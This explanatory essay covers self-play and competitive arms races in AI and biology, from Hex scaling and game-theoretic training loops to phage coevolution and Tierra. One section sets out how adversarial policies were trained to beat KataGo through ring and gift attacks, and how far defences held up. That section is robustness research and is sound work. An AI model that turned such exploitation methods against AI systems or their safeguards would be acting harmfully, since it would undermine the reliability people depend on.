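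Enlarging the board moved the ceiling further away. Each extra row and column multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by about seven. Jones's fitted line gives roughly these amounts, in floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic):

| Board | Training compute for perfect play |
|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 1.4 × 10¹¹ |
| 4 × 4 | 1 × 10¹² |
| 5 × 5 | 7 × 10¹² |
| 6 × 6 | 5 × 10¹³ |
| 7 × 7 | 3 × 10¹⁴ |
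| 8 × 8 | 2 × 10¹⁵ |
| 9 × 9 | 2 × 10¹⁶ |

The largest board needed about 100,000 times as much compute as the smallest, but still took less than three hours on one graphics card. Results from the small boards predicted those from the larger ones well.

Individual training runs also leveled off, each at a different height. A run that leveled off below zero had reached a learner limit, because better play was possible on the same board. On a graph without the line for perfect play, the contest would seem to have run out of new strategies.

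Jones had wondered whether the Hex agents' rating curves would contain sudden jumps, which might indicate that an agent had grasped some key idea, but the curves rose smoothly. Observers could identify separate stages in hide-and-seek, though the two studies measured different things. The Hex agents may have discovered many small ideas that blur together in a rating, so the smooth rise shows that they kept getting stronger but doesn't show how many new strategies they found.

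A toy model makes the slope easier to interpret. Each player draws one random number per unit of compute, and the highest number wins. A player with n draws beats a player with m draws with probability n / (n + m), so having twice as many draws gives a two-thirds chance of winning. This is the Elo formula with the number of draws as the player's strength. Ten times as many draws are therefore worth exactly 400 Elo points, a benchmark that *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) uses for language-model agents.

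Hex's 500 points are not far above that. Jones suggests that Hex players may in effect each have a pool of strategies that grows with compute, and that whoever picks the better strategy wins, but also says that the match could be a coincidence. If the suggestion is right, players can get steadily stronger without any strategy building on an earlier one.

### Other games, other slopes

Neumann and Gros repeated the experiment with Connect Four and Pentago, a game of getting five in a row on a board whose quarters rotate. In both games, ten times as much compute added about 220 Elo points, less than half the gain in Hex. This gives the player with more compute odds of about 3.5 to 1, compared with about 18 to 1 in Hex. Neumann and Gros could not explain the difference. It may come from the games or from the networks, since they varied only the networks' width while Jones also varied the depth.

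Their curves also flattened at the top. The largest Connect Four networks came within 10 points of a program that plays perfectly, and the largest Pentago networks came close to a benchmark player that used a database of perfect moves for the first part of the game.

In later work, *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Neumann and Gros (2024) trained agents on checkers and on Oware, a game of capturing seeds. Larger networks played better up to a point and then played worse. In Oware, agents with different training settings earned higher ratings, so these agents had not reached perfect play. In both games, many lines of play lead to the same few endings, so late positions turn up unusually often in training. The largest networks got better at these positions and worse at early ones, which matter more for winning. Anyone who had tested for a learner limit only by enlarging the network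 would have wrongly concluded that the game had run out of new strategies.

Ratings can be useful even in single-player games. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, had pairs of agents play the same levels and counted the higher scorer as the winner. Ten times as much compute raised ratings by 241 points in Starpilot, a space shooter, and by 224 in Craftax, a survival game. The trend in ratings predicted the results of much larger training runs, whereas the trend in average reward did not. But in Craftax, the best network size did not grow steadily with compute, and Zheng and colleagues argue that not every environment will have a predictable trend. So even when ratings have long risen in a straight line, one can't simply extend the line to find the ceiling.

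### Chess and Go in 2026

Chess and Go have ceilings in principle, since each has a finite number of positions, but no program plays either perfectly from the opening position. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) suggests that chess programs may be able to keep improving as compute grows by many more orders of magnitude.

Recent progress in chess fits that view. The Stockfish project reports that version 18 gained up to 46 Elo points over version 17, and that version 19 gained up to 44 more. Engineers redesigned the network and the training method, and used a network from another chess program, Leela, to reassess hundreds of billions of training positions, so the gains don't come from an autocurriculum alone.

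*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026) provides a purer example of self-play, in which a network started from random play and trained for 2.5 days on eight graphics processors. It reached a rating of 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move, but only 1,658 without any search. Going from 100 searches to 1,000 added about 470 points, the next tenfold increase about 190 and the one after that about 140. The gains were shrinking, but the network had not reached the limit of how well chess can be played, because Stockfish could still play better when given more search. Part of the slowdown may have come from running several searches at once, which can weaken play.

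How much a network gains from search roughly indicates how far it is from perfect play. *Derived metrics for the game of Go* (2020) points out that a perfect network would not need to search. It describes Go networks as "very far" from perfect, and says that people stop training them because of the resources required, such as computing power, not because the networks have reached a theoretical limit.

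Go programs still seem to have room to improve. KataGo, an open-source Go program, has been training on volunteers' computers since November 2020 and has produced 958 networks from about 106 million self-play games. In August 2026 the project switched its self-play to transformers, a type of network that it found stronger and more efficient than all its earlier ones. The rules of Go had not changed, so the earlier networks had missed better ways to play. We can't tell from the ratings how much of the improvement came from new strategies and how much from fewer mistakes. The ratings may also be slightly inflated, because KataGo's networks play only one another. But the project estimates that doubling a network's speed, which lets it search more in the same time, still adds about 150 to 250 Elo points, whereas a perfect player would gain nothing from searching more.

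## Why does competition sometimes go in circles?

If each new move in rock-paper-scissors is chosen to beat the last one, play goes from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. Hosts and parasites can evolve in the same kind of cycle. In chess, however, a program that beats last month's version usually beats last year's too, so its improvements accumulate.

Most contests contain some of both. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) proves that the two can always be separated.

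### Splitting a contest in two

The theorem covers zero-sum contests in which both players have the same options. Let φ(v, w) be agent v's margin over agent w, such as its chance of winning minus one half. Since one side's gain is the other's loss, φ(w, v) = −φ(v, w).

At one extreme is a purely transitive contest, in which every agent has a rating f and

φ(v, w) = f(v) − f(w).

In a purely cyclic contest, each agent's margins average zero over all opponents, so it can do well against some only by doing badly against others. Balduzzi and colleagues showed that every contest scored by the margin between two agents is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. In a small contest, the split is easy to calculate. An agent's rating is its average margin against everyone, and the cyclic part is what remains of each margin after subtracting the difference between the two agents' ratings.

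In one example, three agents, A, B and C, have ratings of 0, 1 and 2. Each agent also gets a bonus of k, added to the rating difference, against one opponent: B against A, C against B, and A against C.

| Pairing | Margin | k = 3 | k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B against A | 1 + k | +4 | +2 |
| C against B | 1 + k | +4 | +2 |
| A against C | k − 2 | +1 | −1 |

With k = 3, the lowest-rated agent beats the highest-rated one. A learner that always trains to beat the latest version keeps cycling from A to B to C and back to A. With k = 1, it climbs from A to B to C and stays there, because neither A nor B beats C. The behavior changes at k = 2, where A and C tie.

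The ratings alone don't show whether a contest climbs or goes in circles. If we count each agent's margin against itself as zero, the average margins of A, B and C are −1, 0 and +1 for every value of k, because the bonuses cancel.

Self-play relies on the transitive part, since it assumes an agent that beats its latest predecessor has also improved against all the others. Balduzzi and colleagues say this assumption often fails when players move at the same time or hide information, as in poker and StarCraft. They also warn that a cycle may be invisible until someone finds its missing member, just as paper would seem better overall than rock to someone who had never seen scissors.

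### Wide in the middle, narrow at the top

Self-play has worked very well in Go and chess, even though cycles are easy to construct. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) offers an explanation. It describes a game's strategies as a spinning top, where height represents strength and width represents how many strategies of similar strength beat one another in cycles. The few strategies at the bottom lose to nearly everything. Many styles in the middle counter one another, but cycles become rarer near the tip, so strength decides most games there.

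They argue that people choose games with this shape. A game without a strong transitive part would give players no sense of getting better with practice, and a game without different styles would be dull.

"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that games can contain extremely long cycles among strategies of intermediate skill. Suppose each player in a large set of Go players has its own number. In the opening, each player signals its number by the order in which it places stones on its own half of the board. Both then look up their numbers in a fixed table that lists the winner of each pairing, and the other player deliberately loses. The table can contain any pattern, including a single cycle through all the players. Half a Go board has room for about 1,000 bits of signaling, so Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. In tic-tac-toe, the same method yields a cycle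 of only 47. Nobody who wanted to win would play like this, so the proof doesn't show whether cycles are rare among strong players.

The evidence for a narrow tip comes mostly from simulations. Czarnecki and colleagues built about 1,000 players for each of eight board games, using search programs that looked ahead to different depths, and added some programs that tried to lose. For a ninth game, StarCraft II, they used results from 900 agents that DeepMind had trained. In each game they found the equilibrium mix among all the players, put its members in the top cluster, removed them, and repeated this with the rest. A large cluster contains many strategies, none of which beats all the others. In all nine games, the clusters were largest at medium strength and shrank toward both ends.

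This evidence has serious limits. The Go boards were only 3 by 3 and 4 by 4. Even tic-tac-toe has more than 10^567 distinct strategies, so 1,000 players are a tiny sample, and the sample may not be varied because the players are search programs that differ mainly in depth and random choices. DeepMind had trained the StarCraft agents to beat earlier agents, which is enough to make the early ones look like strategies that lose to everything. Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge that the shape may reflect the training more than the game. Also, although a higher cluster as a whole does at least as well as a lower one, a single strategy from the lower cluster can still beat one from the higher cluster.

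Not every game has this shape. In Colonel Blotto, two players secretly divide their coins among several areas, and whoever puts more coins on an area wins it. With ten coins and three areas, 6–1–3 beats 5–5–0, which beats 2–4–4, which beats 6–1–3. In a version with five areas, the clusters kept growing toward the top, because a strong player has to mix more and more splits.

This picture implies that if a population of opponents contains an entire cluster, any newcomer that beats every member must come from a higher cluster, so training can't go in circles. Czarnecki and colleagues tested a looser version on their sampled players. They started with a population of the weakest players and repeatedly replaced its oldest member with the weakest player that beat the population on average. Small populations went in circles. Larger ones got further before cycling, and above a critical size nearly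 all reached the strongest strategies. No population was large enough in a purely cyclic game, while a single opponent was enough in a purely transitive one.

A narrow tip makes training easier, but it would also leave strong players with fewer kinds of play to find, which supports the pessimism of Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues about arms races.

### Keeping old opponents

The simplest remedy for cycling is to train agents against past versions of their opponents as well as the current ones. Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017), in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, tested how far back those versions should go. They trained two kinds of simulated sumo wrestlers, a four-legged "ant" and a two-legged humanoid. One group of agents met only the latest version of its opponent, while the others met versions drawn at random from the latest fifth, the latest half or all of the training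 history. The researchers then made the resulting agents fight one another.

The ant had its highest win rate when its training opponents were drawn from the whole history of past versions, while the humanoid did best with opponents from the latest half. Bansal and colleagues suggest that an untrained ant is still an obstacle in a small ring, whereas an untrained humanoid falls over within a few steps and gives its opponent nothing to learn from. Old opponents can therefore prevent forgetting or cause disengagement, depending on how poorly an untrained agent performs. The comparison covered a single task, and the agents fought only one another, so it doesn't show whether a different kind of opponent could have exploited a weakness in any of them.

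Suppose k = 3 and the history holds one copy each of our three agents, A, B and C. C does best against all three together, so the learner stays with C and adds another copy to the history. It switches to A only once the history holds more than seven copies of C. The learner still cycles, but it stays with each agent for longer and longer, and the history approaches a mix of four-ninths A, one-ninth B and four-ninths C. No agent has a positive margin against that mix. Each agent still loses to one of the others, though, so a researcher who kept only the latest version would discard the mix, which is the useful result.

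### Training against the best mix

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a method that looks for such a mix directly. It is called policy-space response oracles, or PSRO. The "oracle" is any learning method that can train a good reply to a given set of opponents. The procedure is a loop:

1. Play every agent in the population against every other and record the results in a table.
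2. Calculate the Nash equilibrium of that table, which is a mix of existing agents that none of them can beat.
3. Train a new agent to beat the mix.
4. Add the new agent to the population and start again.

With k = 3 and a population of just A, the best reply is B. With A and B in the population, the equilibrium is always to play B, and the best reply to B is C. Once all three are present, the equilibrium is to play A four-ninths of the time, B one-ninth and C four-ninths, and the loop stops because nothing beats this mix. A, the lowest-rated agent, appears as often as C, the highest-rated, because only A beats C.

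Lanctot and colleagues report that, in a game with hidden information, their method produced counter-strategies that exploited opponents' mistakes without taking large risks. It also greatly reduced a problem in cooperative games, where agents that learned together became too dependent on each other's habits to work with anyone else.

Balduzzi and colleagues changed the third step so that each agent in the mix produces a new one, which trains only against the agents that the original already beats or ties. Rock, for example, trains against scissors but not paper. If rock trained to stop losing to paper, it would become more like scissors. Paper would likewise become more like rock, and scissors more like paper, so the population would lose its variety.

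The researchers compared the methods on Blotto with ten coins and three areas, and on a continuous game in which players place servers to attract nine customers. Their method produced the strongest population in both games across a wide range of training budgets. Standard response oracles came next, about level with a simpler method that trains against all earlier agents equally, and self-play came last. Part of self-play's disadvantage came from keeping only its final agent. When the researchers kept every agent, self-play was still last in the server game but slightly overtook the standard methods in Blotto. This version of Blotto is a small test, with only 66 ways to divide the coins. *Modelling Behavioural Diversity for Learning in Open-Ended Games* (2021) also warns that a method that fails to find varied strategies gets trapped in local cycles that are easy to exploit.

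In a large game, every pass through the loop requires a full training run, and the number of pairings grows with the square of the population size. The loop can also stop before it reaches a true equilibrium, because the learner may fail to find a better agent even when one exists.

### AlphaStar's league

DeepMind's AlphaStar is the best-known attempt to apply such ideas to a complex game. In StarCraft II, players build an economy and an army while most of the map is hidden, and each kind of army is vulnerable to some other kind. AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level, the top tier of ranked human play, by training a league of agents. Some of these were "exploiters", trained to find weaknesses in other agents rather than to play well in general. The agents they exploited then trained against them.

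Czarnecki and colleagues report that the final league contained 900 agents, covering all three of the game's races and a wide range of skill. In their results table, cycles appeared only after exploiters joined. The exploiters presumably brought out counter-strategies that the main agents would not have met by playing one another. In the three-agent example, they found the missing A before C appeared unbeatable.

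It is harder to judge how much of AlphaStar's success came from the league, because its agents began by imitating human games. In the spinning-top picture, this lets a learner start above much of the widest part. Czarnecki and colleagues argue more generally that good starting strategies reduce the variety of opponents a learner needs. Even AlphaStar's exploiters found only the weaknesses that their own training could reach.

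### How a weak player beats KataGo

Go seemed to need none of this, because both players see the whole board, they take turns, and plain self-play had produced programs far stronger than any person. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested one of these programs, KataGo, by freezing it and training a new network, the attacker, solely to beat it.

The attacker learned only from its own moves, and when it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. An untrained attacker would lose every game to the full program, so the researchers started it against early, weaker versions of KataGo and moved it up whenever it won often enough. They later made KataGo harder to beat by letting it search more positions per move.

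The first attacker exploited the scoring rules by getting KataGo, playing without search, to pass too early and end a game it was about to win. This worked in 99.9% of games, and training the attacker took 0.13% as much computing power as training KataGo. After the researchers restricted when KataGo could pass, the attacker lost all 1,000 of its games.

They then trained another attacker against the protected program, and it found a deeper weakness. The attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. The researchers call this a "cyclic" attack because of the shape of the stones, not because strategies go in circles, so "ring attack" is a clearer name.

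The ring attack won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the unprotected KataGo when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, enough to make it much stronger than the best human players. When KataGo searched ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer, it still lost 72% of 50 games. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo.

The attacker beats KataGo, a superhuman Go program, but loses easily to amateurs. KataGo beats professionals, who beat amateurs, so the results form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors.

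People can use the trick too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then, without help from a computer, won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. The expert won even after giving KataGo nine extra stones, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Other people have since beaten several other leading Go programs in the same way. The published test shows that a strong player can copy a weak program's strategy, but not that any beginner could.

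Wang and colleagues present their result as evidence against the spinning-top picture, which implies that cycles fade among very strong players. The result refutes the simple version, in which every strategy on a higher level beats every strategy on a lower one. It is consistent with the version with clusters, which allows an individual weak strategy to beat an individual strong one. But even under that version, someone who has trained a single strong agent can't assume it will beat every weaker one. The players that Czarnecki and colleagues sampled on tiny boards included none that had trained to exploit another player, so their method was unlikely to uncover this kind of weakness.

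Self-play probably missed the ring attack because both players made the same error. If KataGo's network wrongly rates a ring as safe, the copy it plays against is unlikely to attack one. The training games then contain no captured rings that would correct the error.

### Attempts at repair

KataGo's developers began to repair the weakness in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of self-play games from positions in which a ring attack was under way. They later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that a repaired network from May 2023 beat the original attacker in 94.1% of games, even without search. But when Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further against the repaired networks, it learned a slightly different ring attack and won 47% of games.

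In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues examined this repair and two others. The table shows how new attackers did against each defended program and against the undefended one.

| Program under attack | Attack | Positions KataGo-style search examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 network, no defense | Ring | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023 network, practice positions | Ring | 4,096 | 47% |
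| December 2023 network, more positions | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 network, more positions | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024 network, positions from newer attacks | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Network after nine rounds of attack and defense | Ring | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer network | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the new "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones. A rule against repeating earlier positions then stops KataGo from capturing one in return, which brings a dead group of the attacker's stones back to life. The mistake is hard to explain, because KataGo's network receives direct information about which moves that rule forbids. More search weakens this attack considerably. It also weakens the ring attack on the December 2023 network. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work by the research group FAR.AI, reports that the ring attack's win rate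 drops from 65% to 27% when KataGo searches 65,536 positions per move.

In each of the nine rounds of attack and defense, the researchers first trained KataGo with 18% of its games against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker to beat the improved KataGo. Given a modest amount of search, each new defender usually beat all the earlier attackers, and the attackers likewise beat earlier defenders. Judged by their results against old opponents, both sides improved steadily and never went in circles.

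Yet the arms race did not produce a sound defender. Tseng and colleagues trained a new attacker that had seen none of the intermediate rounds, using less than 5% of the computing power spent on the final defender. It won 81% of games when the defender searched 512 positions per move, but only 4% when the defender searched 4,096. Like every attacker in the nine rounds, it used a ring, and these attacks differed mainly in the ring's size, its location and the stones inside it. To a person these variations look alike and are equally easy to defend against, but the network seems to have learned each one separately without forming the general idea.

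A convolutional network like KataGo's builds up its view of the board from small neighborhoods, so it might judge a large ring badly. To test whether this caused the weakness, the researchers trained a Go program with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The program reached the level of top human players with enough search, but it was also vulnerable to the ring. Even the original attacker, which had never played against it, won 2.5% of games. Self-play is therefore a likely cause, though the researchers can't exclude a more general weakness of deep learning.

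Both groups suggest training with a varied population, using response oracles or something like AlphaStar's league, but neither tried it on Go. One obstacle is the computing power required. In the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing power as training the defenders.

### Go in 2026

The newest network in these tests dates from May 2024, so the win rates don't measure how vulnerable the networks of 2025 and 2026 are. KataGo's switch to transformers in August 2026 may have helped, but the earlier transformer's losses are a reason to doubt that changing the network type alone will fix the problem.

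People remain far behind KataGo in ordinary play. In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played a three-game match against it in Seoul. Shin started with two extra stones, worth about 17 points, and had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during Shin's turns, according to a Chinese newspaper report, 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). Shin lost the first game badly and won the second by 4.5 points, by simplifying the position early and protecting the lead. 강's *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (2026) reports that Shin also won the third, by 11.5 points.

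A month later, the former world champion Ke Jie said on a livestream that people could now beat the best Go programs by "playing dumb". *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes the method as making chaotic moves that the program follows until its position collapses. Ke said this worked even for a player who gave the program nine handicap stones. His remark was about programs in general and was not a test of a 2026 network, but it agrees with Wang and colleagues' measurements of earlier networks.

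The strongest human player needed a two-stone head start to beat KataGo by good play, but an expert using a trick could give a slightly older version a nine-stone head start and still win. A single strength rating can't account for both results.

### How ratings rise over a gap

A rating averages a player's results over the opponents it faces, so a rare opponent hardly affects it. Suppose a program wins 900 of 1,000 games, and one of its losses is to a ring attack. If it learned to stop every ring attack, it would win 901, which is worth about two Elo points, far less than KataGo gains from a faster network. In pure self-play, where no opponent tries a ring attack, fixing the weakness would not raise the rating.

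Game theorists measure a player's weaknesses by its exploitability, which is how much more the best possible opponent could gain against it than against perfect play. Nobody can calculate this for Go, but any successful attacker gives a lower bound. A player's rating can rise while its exploitability stays the same or rises too, if the player improves against the opponents it meets but keeps or worsens a weakness they don't exploit.

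The gap in KataGo's play came from the learner rather than the game. The rules of Go had always permitted the ring attack and a defense against it, but KataGo learned neither through self-play. This kind of limit is harder to notice than an ordinary plateau. KataGo kept getting stronger in other ways, so its rating never leveled off.

Similar weaknesses appear outside Go. In *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, Samvelyan (2024) searched for weaknesses in TiZero, a program that plays simulated football. The search divided the field into 160 cells, grouped situations by which cell the ball was in, varied the players' positions, and kept the situations in which other programs would have done much better than TiZero. It found many, including some in which TiZero mishandled the offside rule.

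*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a forum discussion of the ring attack, asks whether KataGo has one or two faults that more training could remove, or so many that a new attacker will always find another. Later experiments give some support to both possibilities. Most attackers converged on the ring, which suggests one deep fault, but the gift attack shows that there was at least one other. Tseng and colleagues propose judging a program partly by how much computing power it takes to train an attacker that beats it. Training the gift attack took 6% as much computing power as training its victim, and the figure for the last attacker in the nine-round arms race was 26%. If a program's rating rose while that figure stayed low, the program would mainly be getting better at beating opponents like itself.

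## Did arms races in nature and artificial life keep producing novelty?

The nine-round contest between KataGo and its attackers produced steady improvement, but mostly through variations on one trick. In nature, new kinds of organisms have kept appearing over billions of years of competition. The fossil record alone can't show that competition caused this novelty, because climates, continents and food supplies also changed. Researchers can hold the surroundings constant when they work with bacteria or simulated organisms.

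### Running to stay in place

*Arms races between and within species* (Dawkins and Krebs, 1979) described how an adaptation in one lineage, such as greater speed in a predator, can favor a counter-adaptation in another, and how this exchange can escalate. The pressure on the two sides can be unequal. Selection acts more strongly on rabbits than on foxes, because losing a chase kills the rabbit but only deprives the fox of a dinner. Dawkins and Krebs call this the life-dinner principle.

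Dawkins and Krebs did not expect every arms race to last. One side may drive the other extinct, or reach its optimum and prevent the other from reaching its own. Both may settle at a local optimum, as Dawkins and Krebs suggest flowers and bees have done. Or the race may cycle forever without continuing to produce anything new. They also thought that competing species tend to become different from each other instead of escalating. The species in Neural MMO similarly settled in separate regions.

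Leigh Van Valen's Red Queen hypothesis (1973) is also about constant change more than progress. According to the Digital Atlas of Ancient Life's *Abiotic vs. biotic causes of macroevolution*, Van Valen used the lifespans of 25,000 taxonomic groups to argue that extinction rates stay constant over very long periods. If N₀ groups arise together and die out at a constant rate δ per million years, the number left after t million years is

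N(t) = N₀e^(−δt).

With δ = 0.1, half of the groups are extinct after about 7 million years, and half of the rest after another 7 million. Groups that have had longer to adapt are no safer than newcomers. Van Valen explained this by arguing that their enemies and competitors keep adapting too, so a species has to evolve just to hold its position, like the Red Queen in Lewis Carroll's story, who has to run to stay in the same place.

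Biologists still dispute the fossil evidence for this law, but the idea of constant mutual adaptation has held up better. Brockhurst, Chapman and colleagues (2014), in *Running with the Red Queen*, distinguish three forms of it:

- Fluctuating: parasites adapt to the most common type of host, so rare types do better and become common in turn.
- Escalatory: each side gains by exceeding the other on a single scale. Camellias evolve thicker fruit walls, for example, and the weevils that bore into them evolve longer snouts.
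- Chase: the victim evolves away from its enemy in any of several directions, and the enemy follows. Pine cones and the bills of the crossbills that eat their seeds seem to have changed in this way.

Of the three, only the chase clearly depends on new traits. A longer snout, like locking the same ramps faster, improves an existing strategy rather than adding a new one. Escalation also takes up more of an animal's resources. Some garter snakes resist far more or far less poison than the local newts contain, which may mean that one side has begun to lose defenses it no longer needs.

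### Bacteria against viruses

Biologists can follow an arms race from its start by growing bacteria together with phages, the viruses that infect them. *Bacteria–phage coevolution as a driver of ecological and evolutionary processes in microbial communities*, a review, reports that in early experiments, most of them on *Escherichia coli*, the race lasted only half a cycle to one and a half cycles. In a full cycle, the bacteria evolve resistance and the phages then overcome it. The bacteria evolved changes to the surface molecules that the phages attach to, and the phages never overcame the last change.

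Another pair, the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* and a phage called Φ2, kept coevolving for much longer. Hall and colleagues described the experiment in *Host-parasite coevolutionary arms races give way to fluctuating selection* (2011), and a 2025 review, *Factors Affecting Phage–Bacteria Coevolution Dynamics*, gives its length as sixty rounds. In each round of such an experiment, researchers move a small sample of bacteria and phages into fresh food and let them grow again.

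Frozen samples let researchers test each side against opponents from other times, as master tournaments do for evolved programs. *Understanding the ecology and evolution of host–parasite interactions across scales* describes two patterns these tests can reveal. In an arms race, phages infect more and more kinds of bacteria, and the bacteria resist more and more kinds of phage. Under fluctuating selection, each side does best against opponents from the recent past and loses its ability to deal with older ones.

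Hall and colleagues combined infection data with changes in the gene for the phage's tail fiber, a structure that helps determine which bacteria the phage can infect. At first, the bacteria evolved to resist a wider range of phages, and the phages evolved to infect a wider range of bacteria. Then the arms race slowed, while fluctuating selection continued and became more important. According to Brockhurst and colleagues, new genotypes with different specialties kept replacing one another, but overall resistance and infectivity stopped rising.

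Hall and colleagues attribute the slowdown to the rising fitness penalty of being a generalist. Suppose each added resistance slows a bacterium's growth by 5%. A bacterium with ten of them grows only about 60% as fast as one with none. If only two kinds of phage are common, a bacterium that resists just those two will outgrow the one with ten resistances. Evolution then favors resistance to only the current phages, so earlier ones can return.

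The effect of food supports this explanation. The same bacteria and phages escalate in nutrient-rich liquid but fluctuate in soil, where resistance reduces the bacteria's fitness more. *Higher resources decrease fluctuating selection during host–parasite coevolution* likewise found that adding nutrients shifted coevolution away from fluctuating selection. But more food can also change the numbers of bacteria and phages, so the fitness lost to resistance may not be the only reason.

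Hall and colleagues suggest that arms races may generally end this way, since biologists have found similar costs in many other species. This generalizes far beyond the one pair of organisms they studied in a laboratory, but field evidence offers some support. On horse chestnut leaves, phages were best at infecting bacteria from the recent past and worse at infecting those from four months earlier. Other races may end more abruptly. *Phage therapy for Klebsiella pneumoniae*, another 2025 review, predicts that the costs of an unchecked arms race will drive one side extinct.

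### Fitness that kept rising in a constant flask

In an experiment that Richard Lenski began in 1988, twelve populations of *E. coli* have evolved without phages or any other designed opponent. Every day, researchers transfer a hundredth of each culture to fresh medium containing a little glucose, where the bacteria grow for about 6.6 generations. To measure fitness, they mix evolved bacteria with a reference strain and divide the evolved bacteria's growth rate by the reference strain's. A fitness of 1.7 relative to the ancestor means the evolved bacteria grow 1.7 times as fast in the same flask.

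In 2013, Michael Wiser and colleagues in Lenski's laboratory compared two curves with the results of the first 50,000 generations. Both curves rise more and more slowly, but only one has a ceiling. With t as the number of generations and w as fitness, they are

w = 1 + 0.7007t / (t + 4431), which never exceeds about 1.7, and

w = (0.00515t + 1)^0.095, which has no upper limit.

The curve without a limit, a power law, fit better, but it still implies very slow progress. On that curve, fitness reaches 1.5 after about 14,000 generations and 2 only after about 286,000, or nearly 120 years at the experiment's pace.

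Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, tested the two curves on later generations. They ran over 1,100 competitions with samples taken from nine populations at generations 40,000, 50,000 and 60,000. Average fitness rose by 5.1% over those 20,000 generations, compared with predictions of 3.9% from the power law and 1.3% from the curve with a ceiling. The bacteria had reached 73,500 generations when the COVID-19 pandemic interrupted the experiment.

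This is good evidence against the assumption that evolution must soon stop in a constant environment. It is weaker evidence about whether continued evolution needs rivals, because the bacteria in each flask still compete for glucose. Earlier competitions among 21 samples from one population found no sign of rock-paper-scissors cycles, so the gains seem to accumulate. But *The stagnation paradox* (2021) warns against reading them as all-round improvement. The evolved populations produce fewer cells than the ancestor when each grows alone, partly because their cells are larger.

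The choice of fitness measure could have created a false plateau. Fink and Manhart (2026), in *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*, show that fitness per generation can keep rising in a simulated population after fitness per daily growth cycle has leveled off. In their reanalysis of data from Lenski's experiment, both measures showed the same long-term trend. But the measures differed on which population was fittest, and they gave different rankings of the populations at almost every point in time.

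*The impact of macroscopic epistasis on long-term evolutionary dynamics* (2014) found that the shape of a slowing curve is barely enough by itself to distinguish between competing explanations for why the gains shrink. For instance, mutations might help less in bacteria that are already fit, or the most useful mutations might get used up first.

Most of the improvement was in growing on glucose in a flask, which the bacteria could already do. The main exception is one population that evolved the ability to eat citrate, another ingredient of the medium. Citrate had been there from the first day, but the bacteria took about 31,000 generations to exploit it, and none of the other eleven populations has done so. Box surfing in hide-and-seek likewise exploited something that had been possible in the environment from the start.

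### Competing creatures and parasitic programs

Simulated worlds let researchers choose the physics as well as the opponents. In 1994, Karl Sims evolved creatures made of jointed blocks, whose bodies and neural circuits changed together. Two creatures started on opposite sides of a cube and had eight seconds to gain control of it. If d₁ and d₂ were their final distances from the cube, the first creature scored

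f₁ = 1 + (d₂ − d₁) / (d₁ + d₂),

and the second scored 2 − f₁. A creature could therefore gain by getting closer or by pushing its rival away, but the average score was always 1, however good both became.

Some creatures crawled or rolled to the cube, others fell on it, and one kind batted it aside with one arm and caught it with the other. In some runs, the lead changed many times as each side found a way to counter the other's latest method. In others, one side never found an effective counter, a likely case of disengagement. Rivalry can therefore produce variety in both bodies and behavior. But Sims picked out the interesting results by eye, and the published runs lasted only 100 generations, so we can't tell from them whether the variety would have continued.

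In Tierra, which the biologist Thomas Ray built around 1990, the organisms were short computer programs that copied themselves into a shared memory with room for 60,000 instructions. Random errors changed the copies, and when the memory filled up, the system deleted programs, starting with the oldest and most error-prone. There was no contest or score. Ray wrote the first organism, which was 80 instructions long, and everything after that came from mutation and competition for memory and processor time.

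Parasites usually appeared within the first few million instructions executed. A single mutation could produce one kind. The ancestor marked the start of its copying code with the pattern 1100 and the end of its whole program with 1110. When a mutation changed the first pattern into the second, the program measured its length as 45 instructions and copied only those. Its offspring had no copying code but could run a neighbor's. They also reproduced faster because they were shorter.

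Hosts then evolved immunity, and some parasites evolved ways around it. Ray's Tierra page *immunity* describes the advantage shifting back and forth between hosts and parasites. According to a text published by the arts festival Ars Electronica, immune hosts discarded the record of their own size and location, which disabled the parasites but forced the hosts to measure themselves again before every copy. Other programs, called hyper-parasites, hijacked parasites' processor time to copy themselves and wiped the parasites out. Some hyper-parasite descendants could reproduce only in groups, and cheaters then invaded the groups.

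Tierra's parasites are the best case so far for the view that opponents can create new possibilities as well as draw out old ones. A parasite of 45 instructions cannot live alone because it needs a neighbor's copying code. But Ray's rules had always let programs run one another's code, so the possibility of parasitism was built in. Researchers usually count Tierra among the worlds that eventually stall, with later evolution mostly adjusting programs that already work.

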